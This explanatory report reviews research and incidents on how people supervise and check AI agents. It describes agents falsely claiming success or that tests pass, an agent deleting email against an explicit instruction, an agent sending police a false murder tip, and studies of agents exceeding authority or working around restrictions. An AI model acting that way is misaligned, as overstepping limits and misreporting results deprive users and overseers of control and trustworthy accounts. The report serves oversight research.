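Three of the six plans were flawed. Among participants who saw these plans but could not edit them, between 79% and 97% believed the plans would work, depending on the errand and the group. He et al. think the plans misled people because they seemed plausible. A plan that covers most of the request in a sensible order looks much the same as one that covers all of it.

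Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but many of the changes did harm. The three plans that were already correct started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. One errand was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning and then move Thursday's to 8 in the evening. The assistant succeeded 95% of the time when left alone and 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not check the steps.

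Editing did help with a currency errand. The user wanted two exchanges, and the assistant had put both into one step of its plan. Since it could carry out only one action per step, it always missed one. With editing, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Most attempts still failed, even though a tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step.

In another task, the user wanted a week in Japan with a list of sights and a limit on hotel prices. The assistant's plan was correct, but while carrying it out the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request, so reviewing the plan could not have caught the problem. The assistant got the trip right 6% of the time on its own and 23% of the time when users could check each action. Users caught some errors by checking the steps, but most approved the wrong itinerary anyway.

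| What the user could do | Errands completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Check each action | 53% |
| Edit the plan and check each action | 56% |

All the differences in this table could be due to chance. People who took part in both planning and execution also reported a heavier mental load, and that difference was easier to detect.

These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, whose plan-based designs did reduce problems, but the two experiments measured different things. He and colleagues asked people to find faults in the assistant's plan or to improve a plan that had no faults, while Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions on websites. A plan can prevent problems the user has anticipated, even if the same user is poor at noticing what the plan leaves out.

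The high rate at which Claude Code users turn down plans suggests that they read them, but reading a plan may not be enough to spot a bad one. He and colleagues' participants evidently read their plans too, often closely enough to rewrite them, and still trusted most of the bad ones. Programmers who ask for a plan for their own project may do better because they know the project well.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

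Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs intended to mislead visitors. For example, an online shop may slip an extra item into the basket, tick a box in advance, or make registration look compulsory when it isn't. Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), modeled on well-known shops, social networks and video services, each containing one dark pattern. Chen and Zhang worked on both this study and the comparison of four designs, so the two are not fully independent.

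The researchers first ran six agents on the websites. In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the errands alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation. When supervising, they watched recordings of Operator to avoid long waits. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the errand if they disagreed with Operator's actions.

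Tang and colleagues state that people were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. Their detailed results support a slightly weaker claim. The share of people who avoided the trick rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four, and fell in two. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so a single person could move a result by nine percentage points. One of the two declines came from one person. The biggest differences were nevertheless large:

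| Trick | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| An extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% |
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded checkbox | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The result may be due to Operator rather than the supervisors, because the comparison is with people who had no agent, and Operator was good at these tasks. In the first phase it had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks without help, including the extra item in the basket, and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. If Operator avoided the trick in a recording, a supervisor only had to let the recording play to avoid it too.

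The last five tricks in the table, on which Operator had stopped to ask, give a better idea of what the person contributed. On average across the five, people avoided the trick 54% of the time as supervisors and 33% of the time alone. Supervision still looks helpful, but in these cases, where the agent most needed an answer, supervisors fell for the trick almost half the time. Tang and colleagues recorded stopping to ask as a separate outcome from avoiding the trick or falling for it, so these five tricks have no result for Operator alone to compare with the supervised one.

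Some of the gain also came from supervisors giving up on errands. They often stopped when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided the dark pattern without identifying it. This is a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar website, and it takes less expertise than recognizing a dark pattern. But nobody in the experiment needed the purchase, so supervisors lost nothing by stopping. People with a real order to place might be less willing to abandon it because the agent accepted terms that they don't read themselves.

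### How supervision narrowed people's attention

Supervisors tended to look where the agent looked. Several inspected only the product that Operator had selected and missed manipulative claims attached to the others, and two looked only at the tab it had opened. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags but later went back to the website and noticed that the bags might be smaller. This participant would not have picked them.

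Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. That gap is small for a study of this size, and supervisors may have had less to notice if Operator had already avoided the manipulation. The participants' descriptions of what they had ignored are more convincing than the percentages.

The screen layout also made the agent harder to follow. Operator's written account of its work appeared beside the web page, and eight participants described switching between them, often missing an action because the page had already changed. The text didn't always explain the agent's actions, and thirteen participants had to guess at the reasons. One assumed that it had picked a product because it was the cheapest, a reason a shopper would want to check.

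Several other users, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or there was too much of it. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the explanation on the web page itself, with marks showing which sections the agent has read and which options it has considered. This would at least let users look in one place, and it would show them if the agent had not opened a terms page.

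Participants' main complaint about control was that Operator chose among several acceptable products without consulting them. It asked before placing an order, and people almost always examined and confirmed its actions when it asked, but by then it had already chosen the product. One participant wanted to see the top three choices and decide. Another was happy to let the agent fill in personal details but wanted it to stop whenever there was a choice to make.

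OpenAI's measure of confirmation recall would not capture this complaint, since Operator asked at the required moment. A rule based on risk would not require an interruption, because the choice was not dangerous and was easy to reverse until the order went through. Yet the user's opinion mattered most on this part of the errand.

### Where a live supervisor has an advantage

More frequent approvals gave users more opportunities to intervene, but only after the agent had selected and described an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A person shopping without an agent has to compare products to buy one, while a supervisor can answer every prompt without comparing any. Twenty approvals may therefore involve less thought about the purchase than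 one unassisted search.

A person's contribution while the agent works is their knowledge of what they wanted. Seven in ten people who shopped alone noticed the extra item in the basket and corrected the order. When Tang and colleagues gave the same errand to an agent based on Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, the agent noted the duplicate but went to the checkout anyway. Newer models may well handle this trick better. But improving the model cannot supply a preference the user has never stated, such as which hotel they would choose. A supervisor can supply it in a few seconds if the agent presents the options before picking one.

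A supervisor can do this only while paying attention, and the participants in these experiments were there to supervise. In everyday use, people may do something else while the agent works. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background. Any benefit measured in a study session with a few errands is therefore closer to the most that live supervision can offer than to what it provides in everyday use.

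If the user looks up only occasionally, the agent could ask fewer questions and point out in each what is unusual, such as a new account number on the plumber's invoice. This works only for differences that somebody has told the software to look for. As a further precaution, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that the agent prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. This precaution does not depend on recognizing the problem in time. A user who at first assumed the new account number was routine would have another chance to notice it before the reply went out. They would have the same chance with the payment only if the bank allowed it to be delayed.

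## Checking an agent's work after it has finished

Most agents leave an action record, a log of their steps, explanations and screenshots, so that users can check the result afterwards. Unlike live supervision, reviewing this record does not require the user to be present during the task. However, a review comes too late to stop a payment, and it helps only if the user can tell from the record that something went wrong.

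*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's finished work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that Microsoft Research designed for human oversight. The results were unflattering, even though nearly all of the team worked at Microsoft Research and had little reason to make its product look bad.

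### What Magentic-UI records

Magentic-UI lists the steps of its plan. Under each step, it describes every action it takes and summarizes each group of actions. A second panel holds screenshots taken at regular intervals, and clicking an icon beside an action shows the matching screenshot. When the task ends, the agent adds a final answer and a short explanation of how it reached that answer. In principle, a user can trace any statement in the record back to a screenshot.

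In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Many of the tasks still ended wrong:

| Task | Wrong at the end | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetizers to a spreadsheet | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll through the appetizer section |
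| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often estimated a youth price it could not find |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

The agent estimated the aquarium's youth price in six cases. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. One found out because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching.

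Participants also knowingly let some problems pass. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another accepted five of the six recipes as good enough, a reasonable decision for a recipe list. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these failure rates would overstate those in everyday use.

### Three shorter records

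Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. They then asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | What the user sees | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
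| Citation | A short text with underlined phrases that open screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is tentative because each summary had its own set of three questions, and only two answers in each set were wrong. The specification may simply have had errors that were easier to find.

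Participants who accepted wrong answers most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done something similar. A flowchart of the aquarium task might contain the boxes "Open the ticket page", "Find the youth price" and "Multiply by four visits", which would look the same whether the agent found the price or made it up.

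Someone reading a summary of the process can therefore spot a bad approach but miss a badly executed step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the question required. But nobody could have caught the invented youth price from the summary. A study by He and colleagues found the same weakness when people reviewed plans before the agent started work. Most trusted flawed plans that looked sensible.

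Evidence could also mislead people. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. Others opened only some of the screenshots when several supported the same point. People using the specification, which hid the process, found it hard to fit its separate facts together, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other two summaries.

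### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and another link opened the website. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original record. Half of the answers were wrong.

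| | Original record | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when the user found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the user missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a small correction for small samples. Here, people found errors 41 seconds faster, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

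The study had so few participants that the time saving could be due to chance: its 95% confidence interval, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. The saving across all answers was smaller, at −0.29. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people using the original record had rejected.

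The check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a green check mark. A user who scanned the list was rereading the agent's claims in a more convincing format. An automatically generated checklist might add further mistakes.

Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which few people would bother to do at home. Redoing it may have made accuracy more similar between the two interfaces.

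### Work that passes the usual checks

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers supervised a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent wrote correct code for two, code with a silent defect for two, and visibly failing code for two. Participants could not move on until the code passed a set of tests. Code with a silent defect passed, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

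Programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They readily spotted visible failures, but there is no comparable detection rate for these because the tests stopped anyone from continuing with failing code.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, and the defect made its code ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A programmer had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, see that the total was not zero, and understand why. Many reviews stopped somewhere along the way:

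| How far the review got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. In five cases, a programmer had the revealing result on the screen but misread it.

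People improved after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They chose their checks better but were no more likely to do extra ones. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

A confirmation page is like a passing test. It shows that a website accepted the payment form, but the form could still contain the wrong account number. Asking the agent to "check everything" is as generic as rerunning the supplied example. A useful check has to target a particular mistake, such as the wrong arrival date on a hotel booking.

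The 39% figure does not carry over to agents that operate computers. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% across the six coding tasks, so a different selection would have produced a different average. Programmers could also run the code on made-up inputs as often as they liked, but nobody can test a sent email that way. On the other hand, checking a hotel date takes no special training, whereas programming skill seemed to matter in the experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

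### When the agent reports success

Many users start with the agent's final message, and some read nothing else. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compared such messages with the actual results of 361 desktop tasks. The agent, running on qwen3.7-plus, did not fully complete 71 of them. It claimed success in 64 of those 71 cases, without mentioning any obstacle in 61 of them. It never declared that it had failed. In the other seven cases, it ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once.

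When the agent claimed success, it was right 267 times out of 331, or 81% of the time. Its overall success rate was 80%, so a claim of success gave the user almost no new information. A user who looked closer only when the final message mentioned a problem would have missed 61 failures.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deliberately deceiving anyone. They tested only one agent on one set of tasks, but other agents have shown the same problem. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system that divides screen-based work among several agents reported success on 111 of its 125 failed tasks, or 89%. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes how this happens. An agent works through a plausible series of menus and dialogs, then declares success without checking that the file exists or that the program saved the change.

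Some agents falsely claim success more often than others. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that controlled a robot and were told to report whether they had succeeded. Astra correctly reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts and claimed success in three (15%). Two agents based on Opus models claimed success in 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. Some attempts ended before the agent could report anything. Controlling a robot is very different from filling in web forms, but the variation between agents suggests that developers could make them more honest about failure.

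Even an honest summary leaves out most of an agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with action logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to omit things, so the omissions matter less than what the agent includes. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. This is a problem for several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who read the plan and assumed the agent had followed it.

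Some reports also contained results that nobody had checked. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after uploading its changes to the wrong branch of the project, so they did not appear in the requested review.

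### Evidence from the website

A user can check the website or program itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. One screenshot is usually not enough. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) points out that a screenshot cannot show an unopened tab or a record that the current page does not list, and recommends reopening the saved record. For a clinic appointment, the user would go back to the clinic's list of bookings instead of trusting the page that appeared after the agent clicked "Submit".

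Software can do some of this checking. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the computer after the agent stops. In one case, the task was to record one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Two other automated judges passed the work, but the verifier found the extra clips in the stored media.

Strict checking can also leave much of the work to the user. Abrich, who works for the automation company OpenAdapt.AI, used 52 runs of healthcare administration tasks to test a program that checks saved results. The number of runs that ended in an unreported error fell from 32 to 1. However, the program referred 45 runs to a person, and the number completed correctly without help fell from 20 to 6.

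*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that makes it easier for people to inspect the evidence behind an agent's answer. The researchers first examined 96 web tasks and found that only about a quarter of the logged steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters in place. In one task, an agent looking for a cheap apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park. A user could see the wrong location at the top of the page, change it, and get the right listings without starting again.

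Fourteen people used this tool for half of their tasks and ordinary source links for the rest.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct answers overall | 75% | 82% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. Participants also became much more confident, the same pattern as with Magentic-UI. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. Participants knew that the researchers wanted correct answers and were watching, so they probably checked more carefully than they would at home.

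Reopening pages this way works better for searches than for transactions. Zhang and colleagues rebuild each page by replaying the agent's actions, and replaying a click on "Pay" could pay the bill again. Checking the payment record on the bank's website is safer, but it would only show which account received the money. To find out whether that account belonged to the plumber, the user would need to check an older invoice or make a phone call.

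### Assumptions and signs of trouble

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. These assumptions can depend on arbitrary details, such as a website's layout. When comparing prices for a family, Magentic-UI consistently assumed they lived in Washington State if the site listed all prices on one page, as a children's museum did, but assumed they lived elsewhere if visitors had to tick a box to claim residency, as at an aquarium. A short note stating the residency assumption would let the user correct it in seconds.

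However, the researchers wrote these lists by hand. An agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes, so one that missed the changed account number on the plumber's invoice would not mention it. Two participants took a very short list as a sign that something was missing, which seems sensible.

A record should also clearly show when the agent could not find or confirm something. Magentic-UI's final interface did this with a yellow question mark, which would have been better than an estimate for the missing youth price. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed result to the action that verified it and marking claims that have no such action. The claim "All tests pass" would then carry a warning if the agent had not run any tests.

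Such warnings probably need to appear on the doubtful result itself, because a general reminder to be careful may wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had handled a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

An agent's reasoning can contain signs of trouble that its final message omits. Kumar and colleagues found phrases such as "going in circles" or "different approach" in 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones. If software flagged every run with such a phrase, more than two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. A more selective alarm based on several signals worked best on long, unproductive runs and often missed failures that ended quickly and smoothly. For example, an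 agent that copies the wrong account number and pays on the first attempt would probably appear to be doing well.

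## A deleted inbox and a false police tip

Checking an agent's work afterwards helps only if someone does it while the damage can still be repaired. In February 2026, a user saw her agent deleting her email but could not stop it from her phone. In July, an agent sent police a false tip about a murder, and no one noticed for more than ten weeks.

### How the agent lost its instruction

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. On February 23, she set OpenClaw to work on her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, in this case a Mac mini, and can run commands, browse the web and send messages. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to," according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent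 began deleting emails anyway. Her commands to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Yue's post describes the deletion as under way, so the agent had probably removed at least some emails from the inbox, though perhaps only to the trash folder.

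Yue blamed compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. Restrictions that a Claude Code user states in conversation can be lost in the same way.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits what happened. She had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it because it worked. Her real inbox was much bigger. If the test inbox was too small to make the agent summarize the conversation, even months of testing would not have exposed the problem.

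When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the instruction, and language models often agree with an accusation whether or not they have grounds to. The agent also promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Unless the software saved that promise permanently, the next compaction could have removed it too.

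### Why the phone did not work

It is unclear why Yue's messages failed. The software may have held them back until the model finished a series of actions, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, a message asking an agent to stop is just more text for the model to read, and it works only if the model follows it. Yue stopped the agent by ending the program on the computer running it, which did not depend on the model's response.

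A dependable stop control should work from whatever device the user has at hand. For example, a button in a phone app could tell the computer to shut down the agent's program. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox could also stop the deletions. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a means of being stopped.

How quickly a user can stop an agent also matters. If an agent deletes two emails a second, a user who needs 90 seconds to reach the computer loses 180 emails, while one who presses a button on a phone after five seconds loses ten. But an agent that can run commands might delete thousands of emails in one action, too quickly for any stop button. The user would then need a limit set beforehand or a way to get the emails back.

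### The false tip

In the July incident, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, working for Anthropic, the company that made it. An automated test required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, had a form for witnesses. The model filled in the form and submitted it, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

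Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, enter personal data, or make destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model therefore had to judge for itself whether a false witness statement was destructive.

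Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company informed the police on October 7. Anthropic disclosed the incident publicly two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Most of the 81-day delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, even though its own logs contained the evidence.

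The tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to spam, and the police say nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact." That seems a fair description of the outcome, but none of Anthropic's safeguards had stopped the tip, and it failed to reach investigators only because of the spam filter. A detective who took it seriously could have wasted days looking for a witness who did not exist.

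The report covers several other kinds of unintended action, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions to reach data that required payment. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these."

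Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster form of monitoring for a different problem. A classifier detects models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier works outside the model's own reasoning and does not depend on a person watching at the right moment. But someone has to decide what it should detect, and it might still have missed the false tip, because the test deliberately sent the model to public websites, and filling in a form there is not an escape.

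### Rules the software can enforce

The agent apparently lost Yue's clear instruction, while Anthropic's instructions had a gap. A limit in the software could have prevented both incidents. With read-only access to Yue's mailbox, OpenClaw could still have made suggestions, and forgetting her instruction would have done no harm. OpenAI's dots have this kind of access when they look for ways to help without a task.

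Anthropic could have had the browser block form submissions. This would be a cruder limit, since it would also block harmless searches and would not stop some sites from saving what a visitor types before they press a button. Testing on copies of websites would be safer but less realistic. Turning off live internet access is the most thorough solution, and a company can do that in its tests, but a customer's agent needs live access for tasks such as renewing a parking permit.

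Software limits also depend on foresight. Nobody had thought to prohibit form submissions in the instructions, so nobody would have put them on a list of blocked actions either. Blocking everything that could change a website and then allowing exceptions is safer, because a forgotten action stays blocked. However, the agent will sometimes be unable to finish a harmless errand.

### How often agents exceed their authority

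Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill describe a milder version of Yue's case in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user asks which emails to archive or delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The deleted emails are promotions, so the user loses nothing important. The researchers still count this as a failure because the user had asked only for suggestions, though a test that looked only for harm would pass the agent.

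Researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they specified the user's request, what counted as completion, and which actions would exceed the user's permission. In one task, the agent had permission to consult a programming forum about an error but not to post there from the user's account, though the test environment made both possible. The team ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

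Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's agent program. The choice of program also affected the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the three programs and in 18.9% in the third.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. However, they counted only the forbidden actions specified for each task and may have missed others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the results provide little evidence about instructions that disappear during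 long conversations.

Three of the models completed about 95% of the tasks, but across the study's 24 setups there was no correlation between how many tasks an agent completed and how often it overstepped its limits. More reasoning also made almost no difference overall, with overstepping rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% versus 17.6% in 87 matched pairs of tasks). No one has reported an attack in either Yue's inbox or the police website, so better defenses against prompt injection probably would not have prevented either incident.

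Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have helped, but agents may also have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see. Agents that asked still overstepped in some runs even though the user, a language model with a near-scripted role, refused any forbidden action they proposed. Real people are more lenient. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action still allowed about 40% of the actions that the task did not call for.

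### Regret when nothing went wrong

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses the term "delegation regret" for the discomfort people feel when an agent does a job competently but takes an action they would not have authorized. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. They rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, each from 1 to 5.

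| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though most considered the email itself adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

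Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control mainly over actions that cannot be undone and that other people will see. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the two. The comparison with the assignment is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers classified that task as irreversible even though the agent only identified the right file and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so participants may have lost some trust because of the quality of the work.

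The preview the students wanted is easy to provide, and a user learns much more from seeing the draft than from a prompt to approve sending it. But the students saw the agent send only one email in a 45-minute session. Someone who reviews 20 drafts a day may stop reading them, as people did with repeated browser warnings and permission prompts.

### What can be undone

When prevention fails, an agent may be able to repair some of the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench to test this. Each of its 50 tasks begins on a virtual computer after an agent has caused harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent then deletes the message,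 checks who still has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and explains the mistake to the people affected.

The researchers first asked people to compare written recovery plans. In 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to more thorough ones, but they often disagreed about which plan was better. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement scored 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that follows the average preference would therefore often choose a repair that its own user would not.

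Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these judgments and had it choose among ten plans for each task. Human judges preferred the agent's recovery with this help to its recovery without it an estimated 67% of the time. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so newer agents may recover better on their own. The judges also only compared the two attempts with each other, so both could have left much of the damage in place.

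BackBench assumes that someone or something has already detected the harm, but in Philadelphia detection took 72 days. Recovery also means letting an agent act again just after it has made a serious mistake. Yue might reasonably have preferred to restore her emails herself. Explaining an error to colleagues requires another message, which the agent could also send to the wrong people. A user could review the recovery plan first, and might well read it carefully after a visible failure.

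How much anyone can repair depends largely on who controls the result:

| What the agent did | What someone can still do | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted an email | Restore it from the trash or a backup | The loss, if no copy remains |
| Shared a file with the wrong people | Delete the message and remove access | What people have already read or copied |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the first message |
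| Filed a report with the police | Tell the police that it is false | The police record and any time spent on the report |

Yue controlled her own mailbox, so she could have recovered emails that were still in the trash. Anthropic could not recall the tip once the form was submitted. It could only tell the police that the tip was false and leave them to decide what to do with their records.

A delay can make some of these actions easier to stop. Some email services have an "undo send" feature that holds each message for a few seconds before sending it. An agent could hold its emails and forms for an hour and show the user a list of them. Someone at Anthropic could then have cancelled the false tip, but only if they had checked the list that night.

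## How an agent's access is granted, limited and withdrawn

Stopping an agent's task does not end its access to the user's accounts. Summer Yue halted OpenClaw by shutting down the program, but it could presumably have opened her mailbox again the next time it ran. To prevent that, a user has to revoke the agent's access, and how well this works depends on how the agent got access. It may be using the user's logged-in browser session, a login stored on its own cloud computer, or an access token, which is a digital credential that a service issues to an app.

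### The user's own browser session

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small file that contains a long random string. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the user. An agent that works in the user's browser therefore needs no credential of its own.

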